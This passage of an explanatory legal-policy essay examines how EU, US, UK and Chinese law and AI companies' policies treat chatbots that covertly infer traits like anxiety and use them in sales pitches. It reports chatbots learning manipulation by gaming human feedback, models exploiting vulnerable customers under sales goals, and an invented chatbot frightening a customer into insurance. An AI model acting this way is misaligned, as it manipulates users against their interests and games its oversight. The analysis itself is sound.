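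Based on these reactions, Monteiro and colleagues recommend separate controls for different stages, so that users could reject an inference before the system uses it, correct or restrict it later, set it to expire, and approve each outside recipient. These controls could make a chatbot more useful as well as more private, because relying on wrong inferences would make its answers worse. Some participants objected to such errors, including one that treated a job description they had pasted in as a fact about them. However, someone with years of chats could face hundreds of decisions, and many people would stop reading the requests.

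The study is small, and its participants were mostly young Americans who knew a lot about AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they don't show what ChatGPT infers about its users. A company could display a harmless list of inferences while secretly using others, and only someone with access to its systems could check.

Seeing an inference can itself be distressing. One participant said that reading a conclusion about how she had persevered through caregiving and intensive coursework brought back memories of those struggles. A person who is already depressed might take a label such as "socially isolated" as a verdict, even if the system based it on very little evidence. Users could choose whether to see sensitive inferences, and the system could present them as guesses that may be wrong. It could also keep supporting people who ask for help without storing conclusions about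 their personality.

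## What laws and company rules forbid

Laws in the EU, the United States, the UK and China do not specifically forbid inferring someone's personality from function words, but many restrict what a company may do with the result. In the EU, data protection and consumer law would probably prohibit a shop from secretly profiling anxious customers to sell them things. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulation, but only where it has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

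An invented case illustrates the differences. An adult in the EU buys a €900 laptop from an online shop and asks its chatbot about delivery. The chatbot infers from how often she writes "I" and "my" that she is anxious, and it doesn't tell her. It then writes that laptops fail without warning, that people lose years of family photos, and that she would never forgive herself for going without cover. She pays €8 a month for insurance that would replace the laptop but not the photos.

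### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU prohibits outright. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, has four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
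2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The insurance case clearly meets the first condition and probably meets the second. The European Commission gives a very similar example of manipulation in its guidelines on the prohibitions: a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. A system can manipulate "purposefully" even if no human planned it. The Commission includes systems that learn manipulation from their training data or, like the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained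 on user approval, by gaming human feedback. A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate precautions.

The third condition, material distortion, means a substantial effect that goes beyond lawful persuasion. Authorities normally consider how an average person in the targeted group would react, but they can look at a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. They only have to show that the practice is likely to change a decision or capable of changing one, not that it did.

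This matters because it would be nearly impossible to prove that the frightening offer caused a particular customer to buy. Suppose 10% of anxious customers buy the insurance after a neutral offer and 12% after the frightening one. Of every 12 who buy after the frightening offer, 10 would have bought anyway, and nobody, perhaps not even the buyers, could identify the other two.

The ban covers the technique as a whole, so a regulator could rely on the effect of the frightening message and treat the secret profiling as evidence that the message was manipulative. The regulator could do this even if the shop pointed out that tailoring to an inferred trait seems to add very little persuasion.

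The case most likely fails on the fourth condition, because the customer loses €96 a year, which few people would call significant harm. Under the guidelines, the factors that can make harm significant include its severity, its duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. Adding up many small losses is probably not enough, even if 100,000 customers bought the policy and lost €9.6 million a year between them, because the Commission also writes that the individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case". The result could be different if the chatbot repeatedly sold policies to someone already in debt.

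### Whether an anxious personality is a listed vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. Personality traits are not among the listed vulnerabilities. The European Commission writes that loneliness is not covered because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning should apply to an anxious temperament.

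The table shows how the answer changes with the customer, assuming that the other conditions hold.

| Customer | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover the vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| Scores high on neuroticism but functions normally | No |
| Lonely since a divorce | No |
| Has a long-term anxiety disorder that limits participation in society | Probably, as a disability |
| Temporarily unemployed or heavily in debt | Possibly, as an economic situation |
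| Has reduced cognitive capacity because of old age | Yes |

The guidelines use insurance to illustrate the last row. A system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with unnecessary policies could cost them their savings, which would also meet the harm condition.

The third row is a difficult case if the chatbot knows only that a customer says "I" a lot, and she happens to have a disabling anxiety disorder. The Commission describes exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability, which might cover her even if the chatbot never identified the disorder. But in its discussion of social and economic groups, it treats the use of a proxy as targeting only if the proxy correlates closely with the characteristic, as a postcode can with poverty. Frequent use of "I" would clearly fail such a test, because it identifies distressed people only slightly better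 than chance.

Traits that Article 5(1)(b) does not cover can still matter under Article 5(1)(a), because the Commission accepts that a manipulative technique may exploit other weaknesses. The customer's anxiety would help show that the sales talk was manipulative, but the harm would still have to be significant.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c), might also apply, though less obviously. It covers systems that classify people over a period of time by characteristics including "inferred or predicted" personality, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Inferring a customer's personality from one chat about a delivery is unlikely to violate the ban. A company would be much more likely to violate it if it scored users' anxiety from months of conversations about their relationships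 and then charged anxious users more for insurance.

### Why the emotion rules miss typed text

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements. According to the European Commission, this excludes systems that infer emotions from the content or sentiment of written text but includes those that infer them from keystrokes, because the way someone types is a physical behaviour. The emotion rules would therefore cover a shop that measures a customer's typing rhythm for signs of anxiety, but not one that counts how often she types "I".

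Neuroticism also fits the definition poorly because it is a lasting trait, while the Act's examples of emotions are states such as sadness, anger and embarrassment.

Extending the definition to text would not ban the insurance case, because the prohibition on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, so it must meet safety requirements and people must be told about it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

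Article 50 separately requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The customer would not learn from this disclosure that the chatbot had profiled her. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives 2 August 2026 as the key date for the Article 50 duties.

### What changed in 2026 and who enforces the ban

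The later deadlines come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI-generated sexual material depicting people without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. It leaves the wording on manipulation and vulnerability unchanged.

The amendment also specifies who would investigate the shop. If the shop's chatbot runs on another company's model, a national authority is normally responsible. The EU's AI Office is responsible if the same company develops the model and the chatbot, or if the chatbot is part of a very large online platform, such as a major marketplace. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand explanations of how a system works and order a company to keep its data. These powers are important for investigating covert profiling because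 outsiders can't see the instructions a company gives its chatbot.

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, which makes a case over €96 even less likely. But its guidelines don't bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

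Companies can't avoid the ban by labeling the profiling as research. The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A shop that tried the frightening message on half of its customers would therefore not be exempt.

### Data protection law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has no threshold of significant harm, so it fits the insurance case better. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health, preferences and behaviour. Inferring anxiety from someone's messages easily meets this definition. The inference is also personal data, even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), the Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person count as personal data.

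The shop would need a legal basis for the profiling. It could ask for consent, but then the profiling would no longer be covert. Otherwise it would probably claim a legitimate interest in marketing, which it would have to weigh against the customer's interests and reasonable expectations. Few customers would expect a shop to analyse their pronouns, so the claim looks weak. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), the Court held that a social network needed consent to personalise advertising with data about what users did elsewhere on the internet. That ruling doesn't directly cover messages sent to the shop itself, but it shows that an interest in advertising doesn't automatically outweigh the customer's interests.

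The customer would also have several rights:

- Under Article 15, she can ask for a copy of her data, including a stored note that she is anxious.
- Under Article 21, she can object to direct marketing at any time, and the shop must then stop the profiling connected with it. The shop must tell her about this right when it first contacts her, at the latest.
- Under Article 22, she is protected from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

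Article 22 probably doesn't help her, because a sales message leaves the decision to her. But European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that targeted advertising can have a significant effect in some cases, and one factor they list is whether the advertiser used knowledge of people's vulnerabilities.

The right of access is limited in practice because the shop can't send her an inference that the chatbot never wrote down. She would get back only her own messages.

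#### When an inference becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies, and for marketing the only realistic exception is explicit consent. If "anxious" counts as health data, covert profiling would therefore be illegal whatever the shop's other interests. Three rulings by the Court of Justice suggest a broad reading:

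| Ruling | Facts | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|
| C-184/20 (2022) | A Lithuanian law required an official's declaration of interests, including a partner's name, to appear online | Data that indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation are sensitive data |
| *Meta Platforms*, C-252/21 (2023) | Facebook's owner collected data on users' visits to other websites and apps | The ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company wanted sensitive information |
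| *Lindenapotheke*, C-21/23 (2024) | Customers ordered non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy | Order data are health data even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer |

A shop's note that reads "probably has an anxiety disorder" would be health data under these rulings, even if the shop showed that the guess was wrong. "High neuroticism" is a less clear case, because everyone has some level of neuroticism and a high score isn't an illness.

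Raw pronoun counts are the hardest data to classify as sensitive or not. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation almost with certainty, and a medicine order reveals a lot about someone's health. The use of first-person singular pronouns correlates with depression at only about .10. If a clue that weak made data sensitive, practically all writing would be health data, and a shop would need explicit consent to answer an email. It would make more sense to focus on what the shop does with the counts. Once it labels someone as anxious to use her anxiety, it is treating the clue as information about her mental state, however weak the clue is.

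These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed a second omnibus that would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position. They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing rules continue to apply.

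### Consumer, insurance and platform law

EU consumer law may be the easiest law to use against the shop. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive sales practices even if they cause no significant harm. A regulator could argue that the message about family photos is misleading because it suggests that the policy protects them. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot inferred anything.

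The profiling would matter more for a claim that the practice is aggressive. Under Article 9 of the directive, authorities consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An anxious temperament may not be serious enough. The directive also protects consumers who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", but only if the trader could reasonably foresee it. A shop that built a system to detect anxious customers would struggle to deny that it expected to have some.

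The Insurance Distribution Directive requires insurance sellers to act honestly and in the customer's best interests, and to propose only policies that match the customer's demands and needs. Shops that sell cheap cover along with a product are partly exempt, but the insurer behind them must still ensure fair treatment. The most useful question for an insurance regulator may be whether the customer needed the policy. If she already had the same cover through her home insurance, it would not matter whether the seller had used her pronouns to tailor the pitch.

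The Digital Services Act bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, but it probably doesn't cover most chatbots. The ban, in Article 26(3), applies to online platforms, which store information from users and spread it to the public. A private reply to one customer isn't spread to the public. The ban might cover a chatbot on a marketplace as part of that marketplace, though a lawyer could still dispute whether a reply written for one person is an ad.

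Article 25 of the DSA bans "dark patterns", meaning designs that deceive or manipulate users, but it excludes practices that the consumer directive or the GDPR already covers. That exclusion probably applies to most of the insurance case.

The rules are much stricter if the chatbot uses the customer's anxiety to promote a party's message about crime instead of to sell insurance. According to the European Commission's summary, the EU's political advertising regulation bans online targeting based on profiling with sensitive data, which include political opinions and health. Other targeting requires the person's explicit consent and data collected from that person. Using a trait inferred from her chats without her knowledge would fail the consent requirement even if the trait didn't count as health data. But the regulation covers only political advertising, and a chatbot that favours one side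 without anyone paying or instructing it to may not count as advertising.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so what a company may do depends on the state and on what it told its customers. California's privacy law comes closest to addressing this practice directly, because its definition of personal information includes inferences used to profile someone's characteristics, "psychological trends" and predispositions. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see such inferences even if the company generated them itself.

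California law gives a customer the right to find out that a shop has labelled her as anxious, and to ask it to delete personal information it collected from her. But the law doesn't generally require a company to get permission before it infers such traits. As with the GDPR, she would have to suspect something before she asked.

Federal consumer protection law bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have a simple case if the shop's privacy policy promised not to profile customers. But if the policy didn't mention profiling, the FTC would have to show that the omission misled people and that knowing about the profiling would have mattered to them.

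A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Customers can't easily avoid profiling they don't know about. Substantial injury is easier to show than the EU's significant harm, because the FTC can count a small loss to many people as substantial. If 100,000 customers each lose $96 a year on a policy they don't need, that could be enough.

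Under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, the FTC Act applies to the insurance business only where state law doesn't regulate it, and states regulate insurance heavily. The insurer might therefore answer mainly to a state insurance department, even if the FTC could pursue the shop or the chatbot's developer.

State laws on companion chatbots mostly don't cover persuasion tailored to inferred psychological traits. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise. But it excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. New York has a similar law with a similar exclusion.

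A rule in Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots would fit much better. It forbids these chatbots to use what a user types to choose which product to advertise or to customise how they present an ad. This would ban the insurance pitch without anyone having to prove what trait the system inferred. However, the rule covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it wouldn't apply if the user typed the same words to a shop's chatbot.

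### The UK and China

UK data protection law still resembles the GDPR and includes the right to object to profiling for direct marketing. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines vulnerability somewhat more broadly than the EU directive, covering people's circumstances as well as their age, health or credulity. Under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

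Insurers and other financial firms in the UK must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support good outcomes for retail customers. A firm whose chatbot used fear to sell policies to anxious customers would struggle to defend this as a good outcome. The regulator could ask the firm for its sales data and compare the customers who bought the policy with those who used it.

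China regulates the use of profiles more directly. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that market through automated decisions to offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. It also bans unreasonable price differences. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in effect since 2022, let users select or delete the tags that a service uses to target them. The customer could delete the tag "anxious" if the service used one, but a trait that exists only in a model's activations has no tag to delete.

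In December 2025, China's internet regulator also published draft rules that would have barred human-like chatbot services from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, which fairly describes the insurance pitch.

### What the AI companies' own rules say

Companies can change their rules at any time, so the dates below matter. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has the wording that best fits the insurance case. Under it, a business that deploys Claude may restrict or adjust its behaviour, but may not use it to manipulate users psychologically against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions.

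OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also forbid classifying individuals by personal traits, including profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. A shop that built an anxiety detector on OpenAI's models would break both rules. However, the policies govern what customers do with the service and give less information about what ChatGPT may infer about its own users.

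Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans fraud, deceptive activity and monitoring people without their consent. It also bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as insurance, unless a human supervises them. A frightening but mostly true sales message doesn't clearly fall under any of these bans. But Google's advertising rules bar advertisers from targeting personalised ads at people because of health conditions or personal hardship.

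These policies don't guarantee how the models behave. Most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested exploited vulnerable customers when given a sales goal. A written rule helps only if the company trains the model to follow it and checks what its business customers do.

The companies differ most on advertising:

- Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads and other content from 16 December, at first outside the EU, the UK and South Korea. It said that conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics would not be used for ads.
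- OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It said that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health.
- Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its replies.

Excluding sensitive topics offers little protection against profiling based on writing style. A filter for mental health conversations wouldn't detect an anxiously worded question about delivery times, because the topic is delivery. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers would rule out the insurance pitch, as long as a paid message can't change what the chatbot writes. But it wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using a profile to choose which ad to show.

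### Three ways to write a ban

A law aimed directly at covert profiling could ban inferring psychological traits, using the inferred traits, or only using them without disclosure. EU law already takes each of these approaches in other areas.

| Ban on | Existing example | What an investigator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Inferring employees' emotions from biometric data | The system worked out the trait |
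| Use | Platform ads based on profiling with sensitive data | The trait changed what the person received |
| Undisclosed use | The duty to tell people about emotion recognition | The trait changed what the person received, and the company didn't tell them |

A ban on inference would stop the problem earliest. It would also protect people from leaks and from later uses nobody has foreseen. But language models pick up information about the writer as a by-product of predicting text, and a developer may not know what a model has inferred. A strict reading of the ban could therefore make almost every chatbot illegal. The ban could also deter developers from letting models detect when a user is in danger. Violations would also be hard to prove, because a probe is weak evidence of what a model has inferred. A narrower ban on storing psychological labels would be easier to enforce, since investigators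 could search for them.

Banning the use of inferred traits targets the harm more directly, but the same inference can help or hurt a customer. A chatbot that detects a customer's anxiety and explains the return policy more patiently is using an inferred trait, and most people would want it to. Lawmakers could limit the ban to uses that benefit the seller and harm the customer. Courts would then have to decide whether a particular customer needed laptop insurance, which is possible but expensive.

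If function words are the only cue, it is very hard for someone outside the company to prove that a model uses inferred traits to persuade, because the effect would probably be tiny. An authority with access to the company would have a better chance, since it could compare the model's replies with and without the sales goal, but it would still have to show that the model infers anxiety from pronouns.

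A ban on undisclosed use would leave people free to accept tailoring they like and give honest companies a simple way to comply. But disclosure may not protect people much. Warnings did not remove the advantage of tailored ads in earlier experiments, and most users would probably click past another notice. A company also can't accurately disclose tailoring it doesn't know its model is doing. An investigator could easily prove that a notice was missing, but would still have to show that the system used the trait.

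A ban on exploitative use seems the best of the three, provided that companies have to help supply the evidence. The law could require anyone who deploys a sales chatbot to keep a record of its hidden instructions and to test whether its advice to anxious customers changes when it has something to sell. Jiang and colleagues have shown how to run such a test with customers who say outright that they are anxious. A small shop could rely on the model developer's tests, but it would have to repeat them after writing its own sales instructions, since these can change how a model treats vulnerable customers.
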